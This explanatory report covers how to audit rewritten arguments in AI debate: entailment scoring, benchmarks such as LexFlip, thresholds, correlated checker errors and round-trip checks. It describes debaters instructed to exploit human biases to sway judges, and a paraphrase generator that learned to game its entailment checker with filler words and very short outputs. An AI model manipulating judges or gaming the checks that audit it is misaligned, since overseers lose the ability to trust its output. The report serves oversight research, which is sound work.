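# Checking that rewritten arguments stay faithful in AI debate: entailment scores, round trips, spot checks and debater objections

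## How debate with rewritten arguments works, and how a rewrite can go wrong

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to the same question. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. It rests on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, at least when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. If that is right, the judge only needs to tell whose objections hold up and doesn't have to be able to solve the problem alone.

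In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a long science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a comprehension question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the transcript, but never the story. Hiding the story was a stand-in for the gap in ability between a strong system and its overseer. The debaters wrote at the same time, for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story through a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Debate does not help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but results for weaker model judges were mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger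 Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate did better than one-sided argument in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

### Why rewrite the arguments at all

A judge who knows little about the question has to rely on the debaters' prose, which can persuade for reasons unrelated to the answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, over six turns. The researchers left four debates unaltered. In the other 64, they regenerated one side's later turns to exploit a known weakness in human judgement: anchoring (measuring everything against an early claim), failure to notice fallacies, deference to professional-sounding jargon,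 or a preference for longer arguments. They applied each trick sometimes to the culprit's accuser and sometimes to the rival, so that they could separate its effect from that of arguing for the correct answer. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty party.

The tricks moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The individual estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Awareness seems to offer some protection, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

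The 8.6 points don't measure the amount of rhetoric in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. They also instructed the debaters to use the tricks, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn them in training.

Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and explicit criteria for the judge as remedies. Rewriting instead changes the text the judge reads. A trusted paraphraser, a model that the overseer assumes is not working against them, restates every turn in the same plain style.

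Paraphrasing in a neutral style would probably remove only part of the 8.6 points. It should remove jargon, which is a matter of wording, but jargon's estimated effect was 7.2 points with an interval reaching below zero. "Verbosity" in this study meant an additional supporting reason with its own facts, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. It also has to keep a fallacy, since that is part of the argument. For anchoring, a neutral style could drop the sentences that cue the reader to the anchor, but not the claim itself. Speaking order also had a large effect, which paraphrasing would not change. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser went first and 41% when that side went second.

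The case for rewriting looks stronger with model judges, because they are clearly swayed in part by surface features. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models strongly preferred text with markdown formatting over plain prose with identical content. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four picked the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators picked it 57% of the time on average. There is also some evidence that a common style helps. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), one model rewrote pairs of answers in a single style before other models judged them, and the judges then favoured their own answers less. For Llama-3.1-8B, the bias score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. However, the styles were "attractive" and "humorous" rather than neutral, and some bias remained.

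### The pipeline, and who reads what

A turn passes through five stages:

1. A debater writes the original turn.
2. The trusted paraphraser rewrites it in a neutral style.
3. An audit compares the rewrite with the original and either passes or flags it. A flagged rewrite goes back to the paraphraser or on to a person.
4. The version that passes enters the transcript as the rendered turn.
5. The judge reads the rendered turns and picks an answer.

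Some audits can also run on stored transcripts after the verdict. They then measure how good the paraphraser is, but they can't protect that verdict unless someone is willing to reopen it.

The paraphraser and the auditor read the original arguments. Each debater has its own original and also needs to see the rewrite to be able to object to it. The debate's designers must choose which version the opponent reads. An opponent that answers the original may rebut words the judge never saw. If it answers the rewrite, a paraphrasing mistake can carry over into the rebuttal, leaving the two sides arguing about something nobody claimed.

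The judge reads only the rewritten turns. Printing the originals alongside them would let the judge compare the two without a separate audit, but it would also bring back the jargon and formatting that the rewrite was meant to remove, and a judge who has read a persuasive passage cannot undo its effect. Someone or something other than the judge of that debate therefore has to make the comparison.

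A "trusted" paraphraser is one believed to be loyal, but it isn't necessarily competent. An overseer may well trust a model partly because it is less capable than the debaters, and such a model will sometimes fail to follow their arguments. The paraphraser should leave some material unchanged, such as quotations. Khan and colleagues told their judges to believe only verified quotations, and a reworded quotation no longer matches its source.

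The closest role to a neutral rewriter in existing systems is the summarizer, which shortens the discussion or keeps a compact record of it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which several models discuss a problem, reports a summarizer in 21.9% of them. Nobody appears to have published a test of debate in which a neutral rewriter rewrites each turn before the judge reads it, so most of the evidence about how such rewriting fails comes from other kinds of text.

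### An invented example

Suppose two models debate whether a small trial shows that a drug prevents relapse. Drug, trial and debate are all invented. The debater on the "no" side writes:

> The drug may have cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course; 31 of 90 did not finish.

A paraphraser could leave out the dropout figure:

> The drug may have cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course.

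Everything in this version is in the original, but the judge no longer learns that more than a third of the patients left. People often quit a treatment because it is not helping them, so the 59 who stayed may be the ones who would have done well anyway. That was the debater's best point, and without it the transcript contains no answer if the opponent calls the result solid.

Or the paraphraser could turn "may have cut" into "cut":

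> The drug cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course; 31 of 90 did not finish.

The judge now reads a tentative result as an established one. Worse, the sentence comes from the side arguing against the drug, so it looks like a concession.

Or the restriction to finishers could go:

> The drug may have cut relapses by 20%; 31 of 90 patients did not finish the twelve-week course.

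The rewrite makes the 20% seem to apply to all 90 patients, and the dropouts seem like a minor detail about attendance. A quick check for missing figures would not catch this, because the rewrite keeps both numbers, along with the hedge.

### Classes of error

The missing dropout figure is an omission. It would be an addition if the paraphraser wrote that 31 of 90 did not finish "because of side effects", which the debater never claimed. Changing "may have cut" to "cut" is strengthening, which belongs to the same class as weakening, where the paraphraser adds a hedge to a firm claim. Dropping the restriction to finishers is a change of scope.

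People who write rewriting prompts already try to guard against all of these errors. The prompts in *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language bias in peer review by models, require the rewrite to keep everything stated in the original, add nothing new, and leave the strength and scope of the scientific claims unchanged. One also requires more expressions of certainty "where the original meaning permits", so the model has to make the text sound more certain without making its claims stronger.

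Debate needs two further classes of error, because debaters often report what others said and draw conclusions from it. The first is wrong attribution, where the rewrite credits a claim to the wrong source. "The manufacturer reports that the drug may have cut relapses" gives the judge a reason for suspicion that the original did not contain, and a paraphraser that loses track of who is being quoted can turn an opponent's claim into the debater's own. The second is a broken link, where the rewrite keeps the statements but removes the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the debater in the example continues, "so the trial cannot show what happens to everyone who starts the drug." If the paraphraser changes "so" to "also", the judge sees an unsupported assertion next to an unexplained dropout figure.

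Models often make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them, and telling them not to helps only a little. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, then had another model judge which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Across scientific and medical rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though two were roughly balanced on the scientific tasks. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported reduced the average share of paraphrases that differed in certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes were split more evenly between raising and lowering certainty.

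Many of these shifts are slight, and human annotators in the same study agreed only weakly about them, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often a paraphraser would change a verdict. The direction of the shifts is still a worry for debate, because four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the scientific sentences that were originally tentative. A paraphraser would therefore misrepresent debaters who hedge honestly most often, and their opponents could then attack stronger claims than the debaters had made.

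Weakening a claim can also do harm, because a vaguer claim is harder to refute. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had eleven models check claims from scientific papers against a table or figure. When a rewrite made the tone of the claims more cautious, every model became more likely to call them supported. This was true even of claims that the evidence refuted, where the increase was about 2 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy mostly held up, so the effect is small, but it could be enough to decide a close debate.

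The evidence on changed scope comes from summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the texts they summarised. Most of the ten models tested drew broader conclusions than the original studies even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A paraphraser working at full length ought to do better, because it doesn't have to cut anything. One that also shortens wordy arguments is closer to a summarizer, and summarizers tend to drop the details that limit a claim.

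A material error is a difference in meaning between the original and the rendered turn that could change the verdict. Replacing "20%" with "a fifth" is never material. The dropout figure is material in a debate about whether the drug works, but not in one about its price. People will disagree over the cases in between. When Wu and colleagues asked four language-technology researchers whether rewrites meant the same as the originals, they judged 81.8% consistent but often disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning. Some of the rewrites were produced under instructions to sound more convincing or more cautious, so the remaining 18.2% doesn't tell us how often neutral paraphrase would change the meaning. The disagreement is more troubling, because any audit needs reference judgments of which rewrites are faithful, and these experts did not fully agree on them.

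### What an audit measures

Two rates describe how well an audit works. The miss rate is the share of rewrites with material errors that it passes as faithful. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful rewrites (those without material errors) that it flags. The two rates have different denominators. Suppose 10 of 100 rewritten turns contain material errors, and an audit passes 3 of those 10 and flags 9 of the 90 faithful turns. Its miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Of the 16 turns it flags, 9 are faithful. Of the 84 it passes, 3 (3.6%) contain material errors, compared with 10% without an audit.

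A rendered turn can be compared with its original in four ways. Mutual entailment scoring uses a model to test whether a reader who accepts either text would have to accept the other. In a round-trip check, a model rewrites the rendered turn back into the form of the original, and the result is compared with the original to find what changed. In a spot check, a person or a model compares a sample of rendered turns with their originals. An objection is a debater's formal claim that a rendered turn misstates what the debater wrote.

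All four checks test whether a rewrite is faithful to what the debater wrote, not whether what the debater wrote is true. If 12 patients dropped out of the invented trial and the debater wrote 31, a faithful rewrite keeps the 31 and should pass. Catching the false number is the opponent's job. A paraphraser that quietly corrected it would make a material error, because the judge would be weighing a better case than the debater had made, and the opponent would lose the chance to expose the mistake.

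## Mutual entailment scoring: definition, procedure and benchmark results

Mutual entailment scoring treats two turns as having the same meaning if each entails the other. A model can estimate entailment in both directions with so little compute that it can check every turn before the judge sees it.

### What counts as the same meaning

The logical definition of paraphrase also brings in background knowledge. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, set it out as follows. Let K stand for what all speakers of a language know, including word meanings and common sense. Two texts are paraphrases if:

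- the first text and K together imply the second, and
- the second text and K together imply the first.

Whether two texts mean the same can depend on what the reader already knows. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" implies "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if the background knowledge K contains the rule that a painting is the work of whoever painted it. That rule alone doesn't give the reverse implication, because some works, such as symphonies, aren't painted. If K also contains the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, each sentence implies the other, so they are paraphrases. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis accept that it is sometimes unclear what belongs in K.

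This matters more in debate than in most uses of paraphrase, because the judge knows less than the debaters do. Suppose a debater writes that the drug may have cut relapses "among patients who finished the course", and the paraphraser shortens this to "in the per-protocol analysis". A statistician would see little difference, since a per-protocol analysis leaves out patients who did not follow the treatment plan. A judge who doesn't know the term would miss the restriction, but a scoring model that knows it may well pass the rewrite. The relevant K is the judge's, and an off-the-shelf scoring model has no setting for it.

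People accept looser paraphrases than the logical definition allows. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) reports an experiment, run with Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch, on 520 pairs of sentences. For each pair, ten crowdworkers said whether the sentences had approximately the same meaning. In separate tasks, ten said whether the first sentence made the second true, and ten whether the second made the first true. A label counted if at least six of the ten agreed on it. Of the 160 pairs that the crowdworkers accepted as paraphrases, 64% were entailments in both directions, 28% in one direction only, and 8% in neither.

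The remaining 36% include pairs whose differences could matter in a debate, so they should not be read as false alarms. Eight of ten crowdworkers called "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere" paraphrases, yet clear majorities denied that either sentence made the other true. In a debate about schooling, swapping one for the other could decide the verdict, so the strict test would be right to flag the pair. The test also rarely passed pairs that people rejected, since people accepted 94% of the mutual entailments as paraphrases.

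A model that rewrites a text directly from the original ought to produce mutual entailments more than 64% of the time. The 64% figure comes from sentences that different people wrote on a shared topic, without trying to restate each other's.

### Scoring a turn

The tool for the job is an NLI (natural language inference) model. It reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A debate turn usually makes several claims, so scoring one takes five steps:

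1. Split the original turn and the rendered turn into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Use the whole original turn as the premise and test each claim in the rendered turn against it. Keep the lowest entailment probability.
3. Use the whole rendered turn as the premise and test each claim in the original turn against it. Again keep the lowest probability.
4. Take the lower of the two results as the mutual entailment score.
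5. Pass the turn if the score reaches a chosen threshold, and flag it otherwise.

If O is the original turn with claims o₁ to oₘ, R is the rendered turn with claims r₁ to rₙ, and p(X → y) is the probability that text X entails claim y, the score is:

> score(O, R) = min { p(O → r₁), …, p(O → rₙ), p(R → o₁), …, p(R → oₘ) }

The procedure scores each claim against the whole of the other text because a paraphraser may merge two sentences or move a qualification from one to another. It then takes the lowest probability, since an average can hide the loss of a claim. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86.

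The three faulty renderings of the invented drug trial fail in different directions. The table adds two further errors from the same example.

| Change in the rendered turn | Does the original entail the rendered turn? | Does the rendered turn entail the original? |
|---|---|---|
| The dropout figure is missing | Yes | No |
| "May have cut" becomes "cut" | No | Yes |
| "Among patients who finished" is missing | No | No |
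| "Because of side effects" is added | No | Yes |
| "The manufacturer reports that" is added | No | No |

When the rendered turn omits the dropout figure, only the test from rendered to original fails, because everything left in the rendered turn is still in the original. The strengthened claim fails only the test from original to rendered, since "the drug cut relapses" entails "the drug may have cut relapses", but not the reverse.

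Entailment fails in both directions when the rewrite leaves out the restriction to patients who finished. Those 59 patients may have done better or worse than the rest, so a 20% fall among them doesn't establish a 20% fall among all 90, or the reverse.

The table also shows why entailment in one direction is not enough. A check for invented content tests only whether the original supports the rewrite, so it would pass the first row, where the rewrite drops the debater's best point.

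Splitting a turn into claims can go wrong in the same ways as rewriting it. If the splitter turns the drug sentence into "the drug may have cut relapses by 20%" and "some patients finished a twelve-week course", the restriction is lost before scoring begins, and a rendered turn that also lacks it will pass. The splitter may also treat a reported claim as an asserted one. "The manufacturer reports that the drug works" contains the words "the drug works" without asserting them. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in early trials, various models were only about 65% accurate at judging whether a text asserted an embedded statement of this kind. The safest splitter would probably do very little, keeping every qualification and every "according to" attached to its claim.

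*Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger, 2022) gives some evidence of how well NLI models handle the two-way test on single sentences. The researchers ran an NLI model forwards and backwards over pairs of sentences. They labelled a pair equivalent if the model found entailment both ways, and labelled one sentence more specific than the other if it found entailment one way and "neutral" the other. The model's one-way labels were right 92.3% of the time on the test sets of the datasets it had trained on. The combined two-way labels were right 81.6% of the time on a set of near-paraphrases describing the same pictures and videos, and matched the researchers' own labels on 78% of 50 pairs from a large collection of machine-made paraphrases.

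The first two figures come from different test sets, so the drop between them could have more than one cause. Some drop is expected, though, because the two-way label is wrong whenever either direction is wrong. A 150-word debate turn would require many more tests, and its sentences are harder to judge than captions.

### What a passing score can hide in an argument

Entailment concerns what a reader must accept if they accept a text. Arguments also rely on the order of their points, on hints and on reasoning, and a rewrite can change all of these without changing any single claim.

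The clearest case is a broken link between premise and conclusion, such as the change from "so" to "also" in the drug example. A splitter that separates the dropout figure from the conclusion will extract the same two claims from both versions, so the turn will score high. One remedy would be to list the links as separate claims, such as "the dropout figure is the debater's reason for doubting what the trial can show". NLI models would then have to classify statements about how an argument's claims support each other, which the benchmarks in this section don't test.

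Implied criticism is harder to identify. "Only one of the three trials has been published" and "one of the three trials has been published" give the same count, but the word "only" may make readers wonder what happened to the other two. De Santis and colleagues point out that entailment in NLI models covers less than a reader can infer from a text. They had two models list what 30 short everyday sentences stated or implied. People who reviewed the lists agreed with most of the inferences but added others. On sentences about social situations, the models also accepted implied meanings less often than people did. Both models (Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini) date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. If the pattern holds for arguments, a model checker would tend to miss the loss of a hint because it had not detected the hint in the original.

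Emphasis creates a different problem, because part of the paraphraser's job is to remove it. A debater may open with the dropout figure and repeat it at the end, while a neutral rewrite mentions it once, in the middle. The rewrite keeps the claim and removes the repetition, as the overseer asked, but the debater may have led with the figure because the rest of the argument depends on it. The mutual entailment score is the same either way. Before judging a checker on examples like these, the overseer has to decide which emphasis is rhetoric and which is content.

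### LexFlip: small edits that reverse the law

Most tests of these scores use pairs in which wording and meaning change together. Identical pairs share all their words and unrelated pairs share hardly any, so a metric that only counts shared words will handle both correctly. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) instead changes the meaning while leaving the wording almost the same.

The test set contains 373 edited sentences from two Quebec statutes in French, one on car insurance and one on road safety. Each edit reverses or alters the legal effect of a sentence. For example, replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") turns a duty into an option. Other edits delete a negation, multiply an amount by ten, change "all" to "certain", swap "before" and "after", or exchange the insurer and the insured. On average, the edited sentence and its original have 93% of their words in common (shared words divided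 by all distinct words in the two sentences). A filter removed ungrammatical edits, so that a metric couldn't succeed just by detecting bad grammar.

Baral scored every original sentence against itself, against its edited version and against an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. The result for each metric is a margin:

> margin = (identical score − edited score) ÷ (identical score − unrelated score)

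The margin is 1 if the metric gave the altered law the same score as an unrelated sentence, and 0 if it gave the altered law the same score as the original.

| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, lower of the two directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| NLI, edited to original only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| NLI, original to edited only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
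| Prompted model with a legal rubric | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Seven similarity metrics | 1.000 | 0.972 to 0.983 | 0.193 to 0.393 | 0.022 to 0.039 |

The seven similarity metrics convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how close the lists are. Some compare whole sentences, while others, such as BERTScore, compare word by word. None would be useful for catching a reversed claim. Their scores barely changed when "must" became "may", and they did slightly worse than a plain count of shared words.

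Two-way NLI did much better, and the table supports taking the lower of the two directions' scores. Either direction alone gives a margin below 0.5. Many of these edits strengthen or weaken a rule, and such a change can pass in one direction and fail in the other, as with "may have cut" and "cut".

The prompted model's margin of 0.370 reflects the prompt as much as the model. The model (deepseek-chat) scored each pair out of ten and took off one point for each legal error, following the instructions given to human raters. A clause with its legal effect reversed contains only one error by this count, and such clauses scored 6.69 on average. In a separate comparison of prompts, the margin rose from 0.421 with the closest copy of the human instructions to 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types. Repeating the scoring with the same prompt changed the margin by only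 0.002. With the bare instruction, the prompted model did about as well as NLI. An overseer who uses a prompted model in debate should avoid scoring by the number of errors, since a single fatal change needs to fail the whole turn.

The prompted model also scored opposite changes very differently. Turning a duty into an option lowered the score to 4.72, but turning an option into a duty left it at 8.02, and the gap appeared with every prompt. This may not carry over to hedges, because legal permission is different from scientific doubt. If it did, the checker would be more lenient when a rewrite changes "may" to "must" than the reverse. That would be a problem for debate, because Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasers raise certainty more often than they lower it.

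Baral reports results by type of edit only as averages over 13 scoring methods. For edits that swapped the insurer and the insured, the average margin was 0.035, so NLI is very unlikely to have come near 0.670 on them. The figure is rough because there were only 14 such edits. Still, the equivalent error in debate is crediting a claim to the wrong side, and the LexFlip results give no reason to trust an automatic score to catch it.

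#### Three awkward findings

When the NLI model compared a sentence with itself, its average entailment probability was 0.780, where a perfect model would give 1. It reached 0.99 on only 1.3% of these identical pairs. A test that requires near-perfect scores on identical pairs would therefore have rejected the metric that was most sensitive to a change in the law. The test sentences were long and came from French legal text. English debate turns may be easier for an NLI model, but that needs to be checked.

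The second finding comes from a different set of 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students rated how well each simplified clause kept its legal meaning. On the clauses held out for testing, the difference in length between the original and simplified versions correlated with the average rating at 0.641, compared with 0.395 for two-way NLI. The correlation for length was also higher than that for the typical student, whose ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.597. The prompted model had the highest correlation, at 0.755.

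Length agreed well with the students' ratings because they took off points for each error, and the most common error, omission, makes a text shorter. On the LexFlip edits, length had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of any measure Baral tested. So a checker can agree well with human ratings and still miss a reversed claim. The ratings were also inconsistent, since three students gave an average of 7.61 out of ten and the other two gave 4.34. In debate, a sharp drop in length is an easily computed warning of an omission, but a paraphraser that cuts padding will constantly trigger false warnings.

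Finally, LexFlip has no harmless rewordings. Every edited sentence changes the law, so the test can't show whether NLI's score falls because the meaning changed or because anything changed at all. Baral acknowledges this and adds that the edits resemble the negations and quantifier swaps in NLI training data, which may inflate the NLI result. For an audit, LexFlip therefore provides some evidence about the miss rate but none about the false-alarm rate. Baral names a stress test of consistency metrics on long-document summaries, by Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2026), as the complementary experiment.

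### How ordinary test sets flatter similarity metrics

*A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) offers an explanation for why researchers still use similarity metrics to evaluate rewriting, even though these metrics are so bad at detecting changed meaning. The paper compares eight ways of scoring whether a change of style preserved the content, and measures how well each agrees with human ratings.

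BERTScore appeared to work well on the output of ordinary rewriting systems. Its average correlation with human judgments across five datasets was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for scores from a prompted Llama 3 70B. The researchers suspected that this was an accident of the data. Good rewrites tend to stay close to the source and bad ones tend to drift from it, so a metric that measures only closeness will agree with people for the wrong reason.

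The test used 500 new rewrites, written in pairs. One rewrite in each pair changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the original wording but contained a factual error. In the faithful rewrite of the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the two presidents strengthened important ties over lunch. The unfaithful one read, "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". Human raters largely agreed on which rewrites had kept the content.

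BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 on this set, and the correlation for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, fell from 0.57 to −0.17. The prompted Llama model's correlation rose to 0.82. The researchers designed the set to separate style from content, so 0.11 does not represent BERTScore's performance in everyday use. But a neutral paraphraser routinely creates the same separation. A similarity score would flag a faithful rewrite of a flamboyant turn because so much of the wording changes. It would also pass a rewrite of a plain turn that changes only one word, even if that word is "may" and the change alters the claim.

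Pauli and colleagues did not test an NLI model, so their results are evidence against similarity metrics but don't show that entailment scoring works. Their design is still the right one to copy when testing a checker for debate. The test set should include faithful rewrites that look very different from the original, and unfaithful ones that look almost the same. A test set drawn only from a paraphraser's normal output would probably contain few of either.

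### Choosing a threshold

These benchmarks show that overseers cannot choose a threshold by intuition. The NLI model in LexFlip gave identical sentences an average score of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.9, which an overseer might consider cautious, would surely have rejected many exact copies. A threshold of 0.99 would have rejected 98.7% of them. It would be more sensible to score each original against itself first, then measure how far the rendered turn falls below that score. Claims that survive word for word, such as verified quotations, can skip the model. Both repairs are plausible but untested.

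No threshold classifies every LexFlip item correctly. In 6.7% of the items, about 25 sentences, the altered sentence scored at least as high against the original as the original did against itself, so any threshold that accepts an exact copy of the law also accepts the altered version.

Long turns produce more false alarms, because the score depends on the lowest of many test results. Suppose an NLI model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of the claims in faithful rewrites, and that these mistakes are independent. If the original and the rewrite each contain ten claims, the checker runs twenty tests and would wrongly flag about 33% of faithful turns (1 − 0.98²⁰). Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more real errors through. Reporting the lowest-scoring claim would help more, since a person could then check one sentence instead of the whole turn.

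McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) give one indication of how often models raise false alarms on texts that mean the same thing, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. To group short answers by meaning, they tried both an NLI model and a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the judge of two-way entailment. They then compared the groups with those made by one human annotator, using 131 questions with 100 answers each.

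On questions where the human put all the answers in a single group, the NLI model put 89% of pairs of answers together and GPT-4o-mini 80%. On questions with several distinct answers, the two methods agreed with the human about equally often, on 85% and 84% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on another measure of how well the groups matched (0.72 against 0.64). The researchers chose the NLI model because it was cheaper.

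This partly fills the gap that LexFlip leaves by showing that two-way entailment produces false alarms even on answers of a sentence or less. The 11% figure isn't reliable enough to use in a debate audit, because it comes from one annotator and from a method that sorts answers into groups one at a time, so an early mistake can affect later pairs. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a current model might well reverse the ranking. The comparison supports treating the choice between an NLI model and a prompted model as open until both are tested on real debate turns.

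A threshold also becomes less reliable when a model is trained to pass it. Sancheti and colleagues trained a paraphrase generator partly on their entailment checker's verdicts, asking it for rewrites that were more specific or more general than the source. The generator learned to exploit the checker. For more specific rewrites, it added the same irrelevant adjective ("desert") or endings such as "with mexico", and for more general ones, it produced very short outputs. The researchers had to add a second model to penalise such outputs.

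Training rewarded this paraphraser for whatever scored well. Even a trusted paraphraser would come under the same pressure if a debate system trained it on the mutual entailment score. The pressure could also arise, more weakly, if a flagged turn were sent back for rewriting until some version passed. That version might be the most faithful one, or it might contain an error the checker missed. Limiting the number of retries, and sending the turn to a person when they run out, would contain the problem.

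Baral concludes that such scores are suitable for deciding which clauses a person should review first, but not for certifying that a clause is safe to publish. That seems right for debate as well. A low score is a good reason to check a turn, and the direction in which entailment failed suggests what to look for. But a turn with a high score may still have a swapped attribution, a broken inference or a lost hint.

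### Whether several checkers help

A second checker might catch an error that the first one misses, and model judgments are cheap enough to collect dozens of them. The gain depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this on three inference tasks, two of which used the standard labels of entailment, contradiction and neutral. They had 32 models label 1,000 items per task. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and a model's label counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

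The models' errors overlapped so much that the 32 models were equivalent to about two independent voters (1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 on the three tasks). By the usual formula for correlated votes, k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent voters, so these results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.43 to 0.49. At that level, adding more voters of the same kind achieves almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

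When Li and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, some labels changed, but this did little to make the models' labels independent of one another. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new labels stayed more closely tied to the other models' labels than they would have after random changes of the same size. Running one checker five times with reshuffled prompts may make its score more stable, but the five runs shouldn't count as independent judgments.

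Choosing a more varied panel helped a little. The researchers tried every panel of five and of seven models on the three inference tasks and on a set of online comments rated for toxicity. The panel of the most accurate individual models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with individually weaker models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The models removed were among the top six and largely duplicated each other. Since the researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, the accuracy gain may be somewhat overstated.

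The study deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and models probably converge on the same wrong answer more often on those items than they would on a missing number. The figure of two voters may therefore be too pessimistic for an audit. But a second checker would be most useful for subtle changes of strength or scope, where human readers also disagree, and those are the cases the study most resembles. The paraphraser is also a model, so if it misread a sentence of a kind that models tend to misread, a similar checker may misread it in the same way and find nothing wrong.

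This is a reason to combine checks that work differently rather than add more models. An NLI model and a prompted model make a better pair than two prompted models from the same family, although no study here measures how much their errors overlap. A short program can check some things without a model. It can confirm that every number and quotation in the original appears in the rendered turn, and list any "may", "some" or "only" that has disappeared. It would have caught the missing dropout figure and the change from "may have cut" to "cut", regardless of the models' scores, but not the missing restriction. A model can also restate one text without seeing the other before the two are compared, as in round-trip checks.

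## Round-trip checks: experiments on rewriting a text back

Mutual entailment scoring compares the rendered turn directly with the original. In a round-trip check, a model that sees only the rendered turn writes a new text from it, and a person or program then compares the new text with the original.

### Reconstruction and blind restatement

Round-trip checks come in two designs. In reconstruction, a model rewrites the paraphrased turn in the style of the original, so a neutral version of a fiery speech becomes fiery again. If the paraphraser kept everything, the reconstruction should contain the same claims as the original. In blind restatement, one model writes out the paraphrased turn's claims in plain language, and a second model compares them with the original.

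The difference matters in the invented drug trial. Suppose the paraphraser has changed "may have cut" to "cut":

> The drug cut relapses by 20% among patients who finished the twelve-week course; 31 of 90 did not finish.

A reconstructing model has instructions to write like the debater on the "no" side. It might produce:

> At best, the drug may have cut relapses by 20%, and only among patients who finished the twelve-week course. Of the 90 patients, 31 did not finish it.

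Rewriting the text back restores the hedge, although nothing in the rendered turn supports it. Someone arguing against a drug would be unlikely to concede that it works, so a hedge is natural in that voice. The comparison with the original therefore shows no change of meaning, and the judge reads the concession in the rendered turn.

A restating model only has to report what the text claims:

> The debater claims that the drug reduced relapses by 20% in patients who completed the course, and that 31 of 90 patients did not complete it.

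The second model can now set "reduced" against "may have cut" and name the difference.

Either design should catch the missing dropout figure, because no model could guess "31 of 90". The missing restriction to finishers is harder to catch. The faulty version reads, "The drug may have cut relapses by 20%; 31 of 90 patients did not finish the twelve-week course." A model restating this might connect the two halves and write that relapses fell "among those who finished", which would restore the restriction by guesswork. Blind restatement makes this kind of repair less likely, but it can still happen.

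### How the return step misleads

The return step can hide an error by repairing it, as above, or add an error that the rendered turn did not contain. Let h be the share of material errors that the return step repairs, and a the share of turns in which it introduces a difference of its own. If the two are independent and the final comparison is perfect, then:

> miss rate = h × (1 − a)
>
> false-alarm rate = a

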